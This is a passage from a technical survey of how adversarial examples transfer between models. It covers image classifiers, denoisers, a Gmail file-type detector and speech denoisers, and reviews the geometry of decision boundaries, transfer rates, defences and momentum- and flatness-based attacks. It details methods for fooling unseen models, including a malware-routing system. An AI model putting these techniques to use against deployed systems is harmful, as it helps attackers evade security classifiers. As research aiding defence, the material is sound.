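|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the source model | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the test model | 24.87 | 2.24 |
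| Random perturbations that fool the source model | 99% | 80% |
| Random perturbations that fool the test model | 89% | 63% |

The fully connected networks share about 25 directions per image on average. This number depends heavily on the budget $\varepsilon$. If the loss is linear and the boundary is a distance $D$ away along the gradient, the formula gives $\varepsilon^2/D^2$ directions. With $\varepsilon = 5$, an image at a distance of 1 from the boundary has 25 directions and an image at a distance of 2 has six. Doubling the budget would quadruple both counts. A budget of 5 is also large for an MNIST digit, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) says these vectors are not enough to form a basis of the adversarial space, but calls them a good indicator of its size.

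The convolutional networks share far fewer directions, but the figure of 2.24 may understate their overlap. The method fits in as many directions as possible by spreading them so far from the gradient that each one only just crosses the source model's boundary, so a small difference between the two models' boundaries is enough to stop transfer. A single step along the gradient goes further past the boundary, and it transferred between the same two networks in 68% of cases.

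### How far apart the boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the gap between boundaries directly. They moved each test input in a fixed direction until the first model misclassified it, did the same with the second model, and took the difference between the two distances. The direction was towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest input of another class, or towards a random point that the model puts in another class. Their models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained on MNIST or on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection.

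For most pairs of models, the gap was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary in all three kinds of direction. Along attack directions between two ordinary neural networks on MNIST, the first boundary was on average 1.64 away and the gap was 0.32, so an attack of length 5 goes far past both models' boundaries. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had trained on adversarial examples, which is still much too small to stop such an attack from transferring. The main exception was the support vector machine, which had much larger gaps along attack directions when it was the source model, probably because of how it was implemented.

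The linear account fits MNIST better than ImageNet. Two linear classifiers with equal margins would show a gap of 0.32 at a distance of 1.64 if their weight vectors were about 33° apart, well below 90°.

To attack models that distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues subtracted the average image of one class from that of the other and moved every digit a distance of 4 towards the opposite class. The digits stayed easy to read. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. It fell less for a convolutional network, from 99.9% to 76%. A direction computed from the data alone, without any model, can therefore partly fool very different models.

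They then changed the data to make transfer fail. On the original images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the linear and the quadratic model. They gave two pixels in the centre of each image new values, with opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so that the product of the two pixels identified the class perfectly. The quadratic model relies on this product, which the linear model can't compute. Both models were still easy to fool, the linear one by an ordinary gradient attack and the quadratic one by sign changes at the two centre pixels, but neither attack transferred to the other model.

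An attacker could still fool both models by combining the two perturbations. The adversarial regions therefore overlap if the budget allows the combined change, but neither model's gradient leads to the overlap. The dataset shows that attacks do not always transfer between two models that are both accurate and vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues built it to make this point, and they leave open whether any natural dataset behaves the same way.

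### The same mistake or a different one

Two models can misclassify the same image in different ways. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) distinguished these different mistakes from shared ones. They used only images that both models classified correctly before the attack, and only adversarial examples that fooled the source model. The test model could then classify an example correctly, make the same mistake as the source model, or make a different mistake.

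On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, three image datasets with ten classes each, two models fooled by the same adversarial example usually gave it the same wrong label. Across test models, the rate of these matching errors rose almost in step with the overall transfer rate (correlations above 0.99). Liu and colleagues had also found agreement on ImageNet, where two models fooled by the same example built on VGG-16 gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, even though 999 wrong labels were possible.

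Waseda and colleagues also used Tramèr's measure of the gap between boundaries. The smaller the gap, the more often the test model made the same mistake as the source model, with correlations below −0.90. Part of this link is expected, because they measured the gap along the source model's gradient, where a small gap almost guarantees that a gradient attack transfers. But a small gap doesn't guarantee that both will choose the same wrong label, so the models' agreement suggests that the boundaries between different wrong classes line up as well.

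That second alignment is incomplete even between two networks with the same design and initial weights, which differ only through chance events in training, such as the order of the images. On STL-10, about 20% of single-step attacks aimed at a chosen label still led such a pair to make different mistakes. Slices through CIFAR-10 images show areas where even two versions of one network, saved 20 epochs (passes through the training data) apart, make different mistakes. Larger perturbations produced more shared mistakes but no fewer different ones.

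Waseda and colleagues explain this using the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. A perturbation can add faint patterns of both "dog" and "frog" to a photo of a cat, and two models that weigh these patterns differently will predict different classes. They built examples that pushed two models towards two different randomly chosen labels, which worked on both models more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. New networks trained on these images with either set of labels usually scored well above the 10% expected from guessing on normal images, so the perturbations must carry patterns of both classes. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, however, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0% with the labels chosen for the original VGG-16, while a new ResNet-18 got 10.2% from the same training set. Either the ResNet-18 could not use those patterns or its training failed.

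The kind of mistake also depends on which classes resemble each other. The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* reports a test on 100 types of aircraft. When an untargeted attack led two models to different wrong answers, the two answers tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer.

### Pockets and minimum-size attacks

The models' boundaries don't always match close to the input. In Liu and colleagues' map around the anemone fish image, VGG-16 has a small hole inside the region it otherwise classifies correctly. The other four models have no such hole, so an attack that stops inside it fools only VGG-16. Some attackers use momentum partly to carry the sample past such holes.

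A model can also alternate between correct and incorrect predictions along a single line. Liu and colleagues moved one image by increasing amounts along VGG-16's gradient and recorded ResNet-152's predictions. ResNet-152 soon misclassified the image, but its errors fell in four separate intervals, with correct predictions between them. A larger perturbation along such a path therefore does not always transfer better than a smaller one.

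Several experiments show that minimum-size attacks, which stop just past the source model's boundary, rarely transfer. With changes of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness steps per pixel (root mean square, out of 255), Liu and colleagues fooled every source model on every image, but the other models still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. At about 23 brightness steps, the other models' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. Random noise of that size left accuracy between 67% and 86%, so size alone does not explain the drop.

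Waseda and colleagues tried two standard minimum-size attacks, CW and DeepFool, on CIFAR-10. The examples hardly transferred between models, and did not transfer even to a version of the source model saved after 80 of its 100 training epochs. The last 20 epochs had evidently moved the boundary further than the attacks had gone past it. The distances on MNIST are consistent with this, since an attack that stops less than 0.32 past the first boundary will often fall short of the second.

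Tramèr and colleagues tested an attack that searches only the region around an image where the source network is exactly linear. It fooled the source on 93% of images, but only 17% of those examples transferred, compared with 95% for one ordinary gradient step. This result is hard to reconcile with the linear account, because if shared slopes fully explained transfer, an attack based on the network's exact local slope should transfer best.

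### One connected region in image denoisers

The strongest claim about the shape of adversarial regions comes from work on image denoisers. In *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, Ning and colleagues mapped two-dimensional slices of the input space around noisy images. One axis was the noise already in the image, and the other was based on an attack built on DnCNN, a well-known denoiser. They coloured each point by how much output quality dropped. For all six denoisers they mapped, on a standard set of twelve images, the damage was concentrated around the direction of the existing noise. DnCNN lost no quality anywhere in the half of the slice pointing away from that noise.

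They describe the adversarial region of an image as a single connected set. To check this, they added two different samples of noise to the same clean image, built an attack for each, and followed a curved path from one attacked image to the other. Every point they tested on the path spoiled the output. This is good evidence that the two ends are connected, but they tested only separate points on chosen paths. The region is larger than those discussed so far because it covers many noisy versions of one clean image.

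Denoisers are alike even when their designs and training images differ. Attacks built on DnCNN also worked on SwinIR, which has a very different design, though they lowered image quality by only 1 decibel on average. Attacks also transferred between two denoisers trained on different subjects, one on animals and the other on landscapes. Ning and colleagues rule out design and image content as the cause of the similarity and point to the random Gaussian noise that all these models train on. The denoisers' maps may also be alike for a simpler reason. Moving along the existing noise makes the image noisier, and any denoiser is likely to produce a worse picture from a noisier input.

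None of these studies has shown the same for classifiers. According to the denoising paper, such high transfer is uncommon among classifiers, and the paper's maps cover only denoisers. ResNet-152's errors fall in four separate intervals along the line, so they don't appear to form a single connected region, but the intervals could join up away from the line.

### The evidence for a shared centre

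None of these maps establishes that the adversarial regions of different classifiers share a centre. The closest evidence is another slice through the anemone fish photo by Liu and colleagues. One axis of the slice leads to an adversarial example with a chosen wrong label. They built this example on four of the five models together, leaving out ResNet-101. Each model gives the chosen label inside a closed curve on the slice, and they observe that the areas inside the curves have almost the same centre.

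Much of this is expected for the four attacked models, because the slice passes through a point that the attack picked to get the chosen label from all four. ResNet-101 is the real test because the attack did not use it. It also has a patch of the chosen label in the same place, so its region overlaps the others, but the patch is much smaller.

Two regions can have different centres even if their patches on a slice have exactly the same centre. For example, if two balls of radius 5 have centres 3 above and 3 below the same point on a flat sheet, both cut the sheet in the same circle of radius 4, yet their centres are 6 apart. With real inputs, the centres could be displaced like this in any of the thousands of dimensions outside the slice.

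Measurements of boundaries cannot settle the matter either, because regions with the same near edge may have their deepest points far apart. *PubDef* (2023), a paper on defending against transferred attacks, considers two ways in which the attacks on an image might be related: they could cluster in one small part of the budget, or spread out through a subspace with few dimensions. Tramèr's results on fully connected networks fit the second description better. For each image, both networks misclassify the endpoints of about 25 mutually perpendicular perturbations of length 5, and any two of these endpoints are about 7 apart, further from each other than from the original image.

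A region this broad could still have a centre, defined as a local maximum of the loss, the mean of several successful attacks, or a peak of data density. Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima around one image for a single model, so two models would need to share a whole collection of them. These studies did not compute the mean of successful attacks for different models and compare the results. The shift between class averages on MNIST comes closest to the third definition, but it shows only that several models fail in the same direction.

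## How often attacks transfer, and how training changes it

A map covers only one image, so researchers measure transfer rates over many images to find out how common the overlap is. Published rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, so saying that adversarial examples "usually" transfer means little without naming the attack, the perturbation budget and the models.

### Standard classifiers

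Some of the lowest rates come from simple attacks on modern networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* used a single source model, a ResNet-50 with standard training, which includes no defence against attacks. The test models were three newer ImageNet classifiers, also with standard training. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network like the ResNet, while ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. All the models classified every image correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes could not inflate the rates.

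Ten-step PGD fooled the ResNet-50 on every image. Its examples fooled the other three models an average of 6.2% of the time at a budget of 16/255 and 2.8% at 4/255. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, none of the examples transferred at either budget. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, a similar attack fooled VGG-16 far more often, but VGG-16 is a much older design than these three.

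At 4/255, plain PGD fooled the ResNet-50 every time, while each of the other models remained correct in about 97% of cases, even though the attack included nothing to protect them. A selective attack on such models therefore has to be compared with plain PGD.

The regions can overlap for many images even when the transfer rate is low, because the rate counts only the examples that landed in the overlap. With the same ResNet-50 source and a budget of 16/255, the best specialised transfer attack in the comparison fooled the test models 71.9% of the time. So for roughly seven images in ten, some point within the budget fools both the ResNet-50 and a given test model, but PGD usually failed to reach it. With ConvNeXt-B as the source, the same specialised attack averaged 95.5%. These results support the claim that the regions overlap, but count against the claim that ordinary attack updates lead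 into the overlap.

A change of 16/255 can damage an image enough to confuse many models, whether or not they share a particular weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* therefore uses a budget of 4/255 as its main test. At that budget, the specialised attack from the ResNet-50 had a transfer rate of only 14.3%.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each step, the trainer attacks the current model and then adjusts its weights $\theta$ to classify the attacked images correctly:

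$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model to withstand it. The resulting model is harder to fool directly, so you might expect attacks made with it to transfer poorly to other models.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found the opposite in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet and compared them with standard versions of the same designs. For the transfer experiment, they used four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as test models, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 images, using one source model at a time and a budget of 16/255.

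The momentum integrated gradients (MIG) attack averages the gradients along a path from a black image to the current one and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's brightness. It then adds the result to a running total from earlier steps and changes each pixel according to the sign of its total.

Awad and colleagues report accuracy after an attack, which is not quite a transfer rate because the test models also make mistakes on unaltered images. The last column of this table corrects for those mistakes by dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy.

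| Source model | Test model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

With this attack and budget, adversarial samples transfer between standard models slightly more often than not. Samples made on an adversarially trained model fool standard models somewhat more often than samples made on a standard model do, and they fool other adversarially trained models far more often. Samples from the adversarially trained version of a design transferred better in 59 of the 64 comparisons. All five exceptions had a standard test model, and three of them paired a small network with a larger one from the same family, such as DenseNet121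 with DenseNet201.

Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of 2/255 but tested transfer at 16/255. Even at 5/255, a direct PGD attack reduced the adversarially trained models' accuracy to between 3% and 13%. They had almost no robustness at 16/255, so the experiment shows how they fail beyond the range their training covered.

The robust models might also fail alike because they were trained with one laboratory's code, rather than because of adversarial training. Awad and colleagues trained all the robust models themselves but downloaded the standard ones already trained. Shared code can't be the whole explanation, because the transformers had a different optimizer, schedule and image preparation from the convolutional networks, and attacks still transferred between the two kinds. Attacks made on adversarially trained convolutional networks cut the accuracy of the adversarially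 trained ViT-B to 19% on average, while attacks made on standard convolutional networks left it at 55%.

The robust classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* come from several research groups, so they are less likely to share a training recipe. They have the same four designs as the study's standard classifiers. All the rates below are for plain PGD attacks computed on one source model at a time.

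| Source and test models | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 to three other standard models | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Robust models to one another, average of 12 pairs | 5.8% | 37.2% |
| Standard ResNet-50 to robust ResNet-50 | 0.4% | – |
| Robust ResNet-50 to standard ResNet-50 | 5.6% | – |
| Robust Swin-B to four standard models | – | 78.5% |

Attacks transfer more often between robust models than between standard ones at both budgets, but 5.8% is still a low rate, partly because robust models are hard to fool by any method. At 4/255, direct PGD attacks on them succeeded on 14% to 42% of images, depending on the model. The study therefore also divides each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same test model. For robust pairs, this ratio averages about 18% and ranges from 10% to 32%, so most attacks that fool one robust model still fail on another.

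At 16/255, the highest transfer rates among robust models were between ViT-B and Swin-B, at 54.6% and 56.8%. Both are transformers from the same research group, so similar designs or training recipes may have raised the rates. Without that pair, the average among robust models is 33%, still several times the rate between standard models. The 78.5% from the robust Swin-B is harder to interpret, because at this budget some of the errors may come from distortion that would confuse any classifier. Testing random noise of the same size would help show how many.

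Attacks could transfer between models with different architectures, but a shared architecture did not guarantee transfer. For example, adversarial examples made on the standard ResNet-50 almost never fooled the robust ResNet-50.

The pattern also appears in systems that answer questions about images. The same study kept the language model fixed and changed only the image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers the model can use. One encoder was CLIP, which had standard training, and the other three were robust encoders, trained to resist attacks. With PGD at 4/255, examples built through CLIP fooled the systems with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Examples built through one robust encoder fooled systems with a different robust encoder 6% to 12% of the time, and even direct attacks on those systems succeeded only about 13% of the time. All these systems use the same language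 model, so the shared parts alone cannot explain the difference.

### Comparing what the models are sensitive to

To measure whether robust models have similar weaknesses, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* introduces adversarial sensitivity maps. (These are unrelated to the maps of slices described earlier.) The method takes the loss gradient $g$ at the original image and keeps only its sign, or zero where the gradient is very small:

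$$m_i = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| > \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \text{similarity}(F,G)=\frac{m_F\cdot m_G}{\|m_F\|\,\|m_G\|}.$$

The index $i$ runs over every colour value of every pixel, and the threshold $\tau$ is $10^{-5}$. The study averages the similarity over 100 images.

Suppose that, for an image with six values, the maps of two models are $(+1,-1,0,0,+1,0)$ and $(+1,-1,0,0,0,+1)$. Each map has three nonzero entries and the two maps agree at two of them, so the similarity is $2/3$. If the second model had $+1$ instead of $-1$ in the second place, the similarity would be 0, although the same values would still matter to both models. A positive score therefore requires the models to rely on some of the same values and to tend to react in the same direction when those values change. An attacker needs this shared direction because an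 FGSM step on one model raises the other model's loss where the signs match and lowers it where they differ.

Similarity was close to zero between standard models, and between standard and robust ones. It was positive for every pair of the four robust models, and these pairs also had higher transfer ratios. The near-zero scores agree with the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet. Neither result rules out a large overlap, and the specialised attack still reached high transfer rates between standard models at 16/255.

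A symmetric similarity score also can't explain why transfer is stronger in one direction. The standard and the robust ResNet-50 have the same similarity score in both directions, but attacks transferred from the robust model to the standard one 14 times as often as the reverse. The study's explanation is that a standard model is sensitive to pixels scattered across the image, many of which don't affect a robust model. A robust model is sensitive mostly to the object's pixels, which standard models also use.

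Awad and colleagues offer a similar explanation. On a photo of an ostrich, their adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that different models share the features of the object, so an attack on those features works on many of them. The pictures illustrate this explanation but do not show that changing those features caused the transfer.

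This may be compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, who trace transfer to non-robust features. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore such features, but whether a feature is robust depends on the attack budget. A model trained at 2/255 learns to ignore patterns that a change of that size can reverse, and relies on the rest. An attack at 16/255 may reverse many of those too. If training leaves only a limited set of usable patterns, different models are more likely to depend on the same ones. This would explain why models trained separately against small attacks fail together under larger ones, though neither study tests it directly.

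In terms of the geometric account, the two studies suggest that the overlap depends on training as well as on the task. Training can enlarge the overlap, or at least make it easier for a simple attack to find. Transfer rates alone cannot separate these possibilities, because an attack can miss an overlap. Comparing two attacks among robust models gives some evidence. The specialised attack did no better than PGD at 4/255 (5.9% against 5.8%) but did better at 16/255 (48.5% against 37.2%), so plain PGD misses part of the overlap even among robust models.

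### Similar networks do not always share attacks

If overlap comes from similarity between networks, a general measure of that similarity should predict transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on 20 convolutional networks with 14 attack settings, using one source network at a time.

Klause and Bunzel measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the activations of two layers on the same set of images. CKA computes how similar each layer's activations are for every pair of images, then compares the two layers' patterns of similarity. The layers can differ in size because CKA compares images rather than individual units. Klause and Bunzel averaged the scores over layers to compare whole networks. The scores fell between 0.32 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

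The similarity score had no strong or consistent correlation with transfer. SqueezeNet and MNASNet were the most similar pair, but transfer between them was among the lowest for several attacks. A second version of the score, which compared only layers at similar depths, did not improve the correlation.

Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree to predict transfer rates. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate, compared with only about 3% for white-box attacks as a group. But the rates for the black-box attacks hardly varied, which made them easier to predict. The tree's inputs also included the number of layers in each network, which could help distinguish individual networks and link them to their usual rates. They split the data at random, so most networks probably appeared in both the training and the test data. Predicting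 transfer to a network absent from the training data would be a harder test.

The absolute rates in this study are hard to use. It doesn't state a perturbation budget. It also reports that DeepFool, a minimum-size attack, transferred 92% of the time, whereas Waseda and colleagues found that DeepFool examples hardly transferred. For untargeted PGD, a table gives an average of 46%, but the text gives a range of 75% to 92%.

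The lack of correlation between CKA similarity and transfer is only weak evidence against the overlap claim. CKA compares the networks' internal activations, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that attacks on the input can transfer even when attacks on those activations do not. The lack of correlation does mean that an attacker cannot choose a good source model just by looking for a network with similar activations.

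### The same recipe with another random seed

The closest substitute for a model is one with the same design, trained on the same kind of data, that differs only by chance. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured transfer between such models for Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify the type of an attached file. Magika's answer helps decide which specialised scanner checks the file for malware, so a wrong answer can send a harmful file to the wrong scanner.

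For files, the budget is the number of bytes the attacker may change. Magika reads 1,536 bytes from each file. A direct attack that changed ten of them succeeded about 90% of the time. The rate was 35% when Nasr and colleagues built the examples on one model and tested them on another trained from a different random seed. They call this attacker black-box, but it is grey-box in the terms used here.

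Chance differences in training therefore stopped more than half of the attacks that would have worked directly. The remaining 35% is substantial for such a small change, and it shows that transfer is not limited to images.

Using more source models raised the transfer rate until it approached the success rate of a direct attack. An example that fools many models trained with the same recipe cannot lie in a region where only one random seed's model is fooled, so it is more likely to fool another such model. Transfer was harder when the models differed in architecture or in which bytes they read, but adding source models made up for much of this difficulty. When the target's choice of bytes was hidden, a large enough set of source models raised the success rate above 90%.

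### Speech denoisers

Speech denoisers, which remove background noise from recordings, provide a contrast. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four denoisers with added sounds, limiting their loudness at each moment and frequency band so that the original recording would mask them. With access to the models' weights, they could turn the output into gibberish. In a listening test on three of the models, 15 audio and multimedia researchers could transcribe almost none of the output.

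An attack built on one design did not work on another. Transfer was weak even between three released versions of Demucs, one of the four denoisers. Schwarzer and colleagues built an attack on two of the versions and tested it on the third, repeating this for each version. The attack made the output slightly worse, more so when the recording was already noisy, but did far less damage than a direct attack. They used a looser loudness limit than in their main experiments, so an unusually strict limit does not explain the weak transfer.

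Attacks on the image denoisers studied by Ning and colleagues transferred between designs, though they sometimes reduced image quality only slightly. This result may be closer to the one for speech models than it seems, since a small loss of quality counts as transfer in one study and as near failure in the other. The training data also differ, because speech models have to handle many kinds of sound and the image denoisers only one simple kind of noise.

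How Schwarzer and colleagues searched for attacks may also matter. They ran between 5,000 and 20,000 steps for each recording, depending on the model. Such a long search on one model could produce an attack that relies on details no other model shares, so a different attack might transfer better. Their experiments tested simple forms of transfer and do not rule out an overlap between models that a more suitable attack could find.

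### What an average says about one example

All these rates are averages, and results differ widely between models. Among the standard models of Awad and colleagues, the mean accuracy after an attack was 32.9%, but accuracy for individual pairs of models ranged from 5% to 60%. An attacker who does not know the test model cannot tell where in that range its accuracy will fall.

Katzir and Elovici argue that even an attacker who knows the training recipe cannot reliably predict which individual adversarial examples will transfer.

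An average success rate of 35%, as for Magika, could mean that every file has a 35% chance of success on each attempt, or that 35% of files always work and the rest never do. In the first case, if the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries the same file five times would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. In the second, the four extra attempts would gain nothing. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to attack the same files repeatedly and report how often each one succeeded.

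An average is therefore most useful to someone who sends many examples and cares only about how many succeed. It gives little reassurance to a defender who must prevent every failure. Likewise, if a selective attack leaves the protected model correct on 97% of examples, the attacker still can't tell whether a given sample is in the other 3% without querying that model or having its weights.

### Separating models on purpose

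If shared regions make attacks transfer, a defender could try to train models that do not share them. *TRS* trained ensembles this way by penalising similar gradients and sharp losses. Nasr and colleagues faced a related problem with Magika, because anyone could download the public version and use it to attack the private one.

They first tried a published method called similarity unpairing, which fine-tunes the public model on its ordinary task while penalising the cosine similarity between its input gradients and those of the private model. The public model kept nearly all its accuracy, and attacks built on it alone transferred less well. But an attacker who knew about the defence could recover much of the lost success by fine-tuning more models in the same way and building examples on all of them together. Unpairing moved one public model's gradients away from the private model's, but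 it left weaknesses that an attacker could find by using more models.

Adversarial training was another option, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training attacks did still succeeded almost every time.

The defence that worked best scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the private model. It scrambles them in blocks of 16 with a secret key, using one round of the encryption method AES, and the model learns to classify the result. An attacker can train models with other keys, but the same edit to a file then changes each model's input differently. This fits the idea that overlap comes from shared data, since the models no longer receive the same inputs.

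Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker with 512 source models, each with its own key and random seed. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attacks succeeded only about 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing that many bytes at random also causes mistakes. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

Scrambling with additional rounds of AES reduced accuracy considerably. Scrambling also does not protect against an attacker who has the private model and its key. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works for Magika because file types differ so much that a network can still recognise them after one round of scrambling. They do not know whether it would work for tasks with subtler patterns.

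## Experiments that raise transfer by moving samples into shared regions

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found that extra updates made the plain iterated attack (I-FGSM) transfer less well, which suggests that its updates don't move a sample into the region that models share. They built examples on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 16/255. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, the success rate on other models gradually fell. A single FGSM step fooled Inception-v4 on 28.2% of images and ten smaller steps fooled it on 22.8%, even though the ten steps fooled the source model every time and the single step only 72.3% of the time.

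### Why the plain attack overfits

Dong and colleagues compare building an adversarial example to training a model, where the source model corresponds to the training data. FGSM underfits because it assumes that the slope of the loss at the original image stays the same across the whole perturbation budget. I-FGSM recomputes the slope at every step and can overfit to the source model, ending at a local maximum that other models lack, such as the pocket that only VGG-16 had on Liu and colleagues' map.

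Suppose that, along some direction, the source's loss is $x + 0.05\sin(40x)$ and every other model's loss is $x$. An attacker who starts at 0 and takes very small steps uphill gets stuck at about 0.05, the first local maximum of the source's loss, because the gradient there is zero. Going far enough past this point would have raised the loss of all the models.

This kind of overfitting does not always occur. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared one-step and five-step attacks on six ImageNet models and found that the five-step attacks transferred better between most pairs. From DenseNet121 to DenseNet161, the transfer rates were 38.5% for one step and 73.6% for five. One-step attacks transferred better only when samples made on a VGG network were tested on another family of models. From VGG-13 to ResNet-101, for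 example, the rates were 14.8% for one step and 10.8% for five.

Step size may explain some of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues used steps of 5 brightness levels and a budget of 15, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget in three steps. Dong and colleagues used ten steps of 1.6 and a budget of 16, so a pixel reached the edge only if its gradient never changed sign. Dong and colleagues' plain attack therefore changed the image less than FGSM did, which would weaken transfer even without overfitting.

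### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to keep a running total of past gradients and step in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one step with a large gradient from dominating the total. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step, and the best value was about 1, which keeps all of it. This attack is called MI-FGSM.

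If a pixel's scaled gradients over six steps are $3, -1, 3, -1, 3, -1$, the plain attack moves it alternately up and down and leaves it where it started. The running totals are $3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6$, so the attack with momentum moves the pixel up at every step.

Adding momentum to the attack raised the share of samples made on Inception-v3 that also fooled Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled Inception-v3 every time. Transfer also stayed high as the number of steps grew. Successive updates pointed in more similar directions than in the plain attack, and Dong and colleagues infer that this consistency moves the sample past small regions specific to the source model.

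They also mention a simpler explanation. Steadier updates produce a larger total change, as the pixel example shows, and larger changes transfer better. FGSM can be used to test this because it moves practically every pixel by the full budget, which is the largest change any attack within that budget can make. It fooled Inception-v4 on 28.2% of images. That is at most 39% of the examples that fooled its source, well below 48.8%. So size cannot explain the whole gain, and the direction of the change must matter too. But Dong and colleagues measured only the updates and the success rates, not where the samples ended up relative to other models' regions.

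### Smoothing the loss

Wu and colleagues argue that small-scale roughness in the source's loss harms transfer. They replace the gradient at the sample with an average of the gradients at nearby points, in effect

$$\bar g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x L(x+\xi,\,y)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is random noise. This average is the gradient of a blurred version of the loss, so the attack climbs the broad slopes and ignores narrow crests. In the ripple example, the source's gradient is $1 + 2\cos(40x)$, which is negative for part of every wave. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, the ripple shrinks to 13.5% of its height and the averaged gradient stays between 0.73 and 1.27. The attacker no longer gets stuck.

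One of their MNIST results fits this argument. Single-step examples built on a network with no hidden layers, whose scores are linear in the pixels, fooled deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time. Examples built on a network with eight hidden layers fooled the other networks only 29% to 31% of the time. The shallow network's smooth loss may be the reason, though depth changes other things too. The result conflicts with Charles and colleagues' finding that attacks built on linear classifiers transferred poorly to networks.

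### Flatness

Smoothing changes the path of an attack, while flatness concerns the place where it stops. Flatness can help a sample transfer. For example, if the test model's loss were a copy of the source model's loss shifted slightly to one side, a sample on a sharp peak of the source's loss would have a much lower loss on the test model, while a sample on a broad plateau would keep a high loss on both.

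LGV (2022), short for large geometric vicinity, collects versions of the source model from a wide, flat region of weights that all work well. The attacker trains the source a little longer at a high learning rate, saves several versions along the way, and attacks them in random order. An example that fools them all cannot depend on one exact set of weights, and changing the weights slightly often has the same effect on a network's output as changing the input slightly.

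Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN, 2023), the attack that aims at flat local maxima, works on the input directly. It looks for samples where the loss $L$ is high and its gradient $g$ is short, so the attacker maximises $L - \lambda\|g\|$ for some weight $\lambda$. The gradient of this objective contains the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which is too large to compute for an image:

$$\nabla\big(L - \lambda\|g\|\big) = g - \lambda\,\frac{H g}{\|g\|}.$$

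The attacker can avoid computing it. Let $v = -g/\|g\|$ be the downhill direction. Over a short distance $r$, the gradient changes by about $rHv$, and substituting this gives

$$g - \lambda\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|} \;\approx\; \Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{r}\Big)\,g(x) + \frac{\lambda}{r}\,g(x+rv).$$

The update is a weighted average of the gradient at the sample and the gradient slightly downhill from it. PGN computes this weighted average at many random points around the sample and averages the results.

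In a February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested such attacks under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 as the source, a budget of 16/255 and usually ten steps. The table shows the average success rate on the seven other models with standard training.

| Attack | What it adds | Average success on seven test models |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | – | 19.6% |
| FGSM | one full-size step instead of ten | 28.5% |
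| MI-FGSM | momentum | 34.3% |
| GNP | gradient-length penalty | 42.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | momentum, corrected by nearby gradients | 54.6% |
| GRA | average of nearby gradients | 71.7% |
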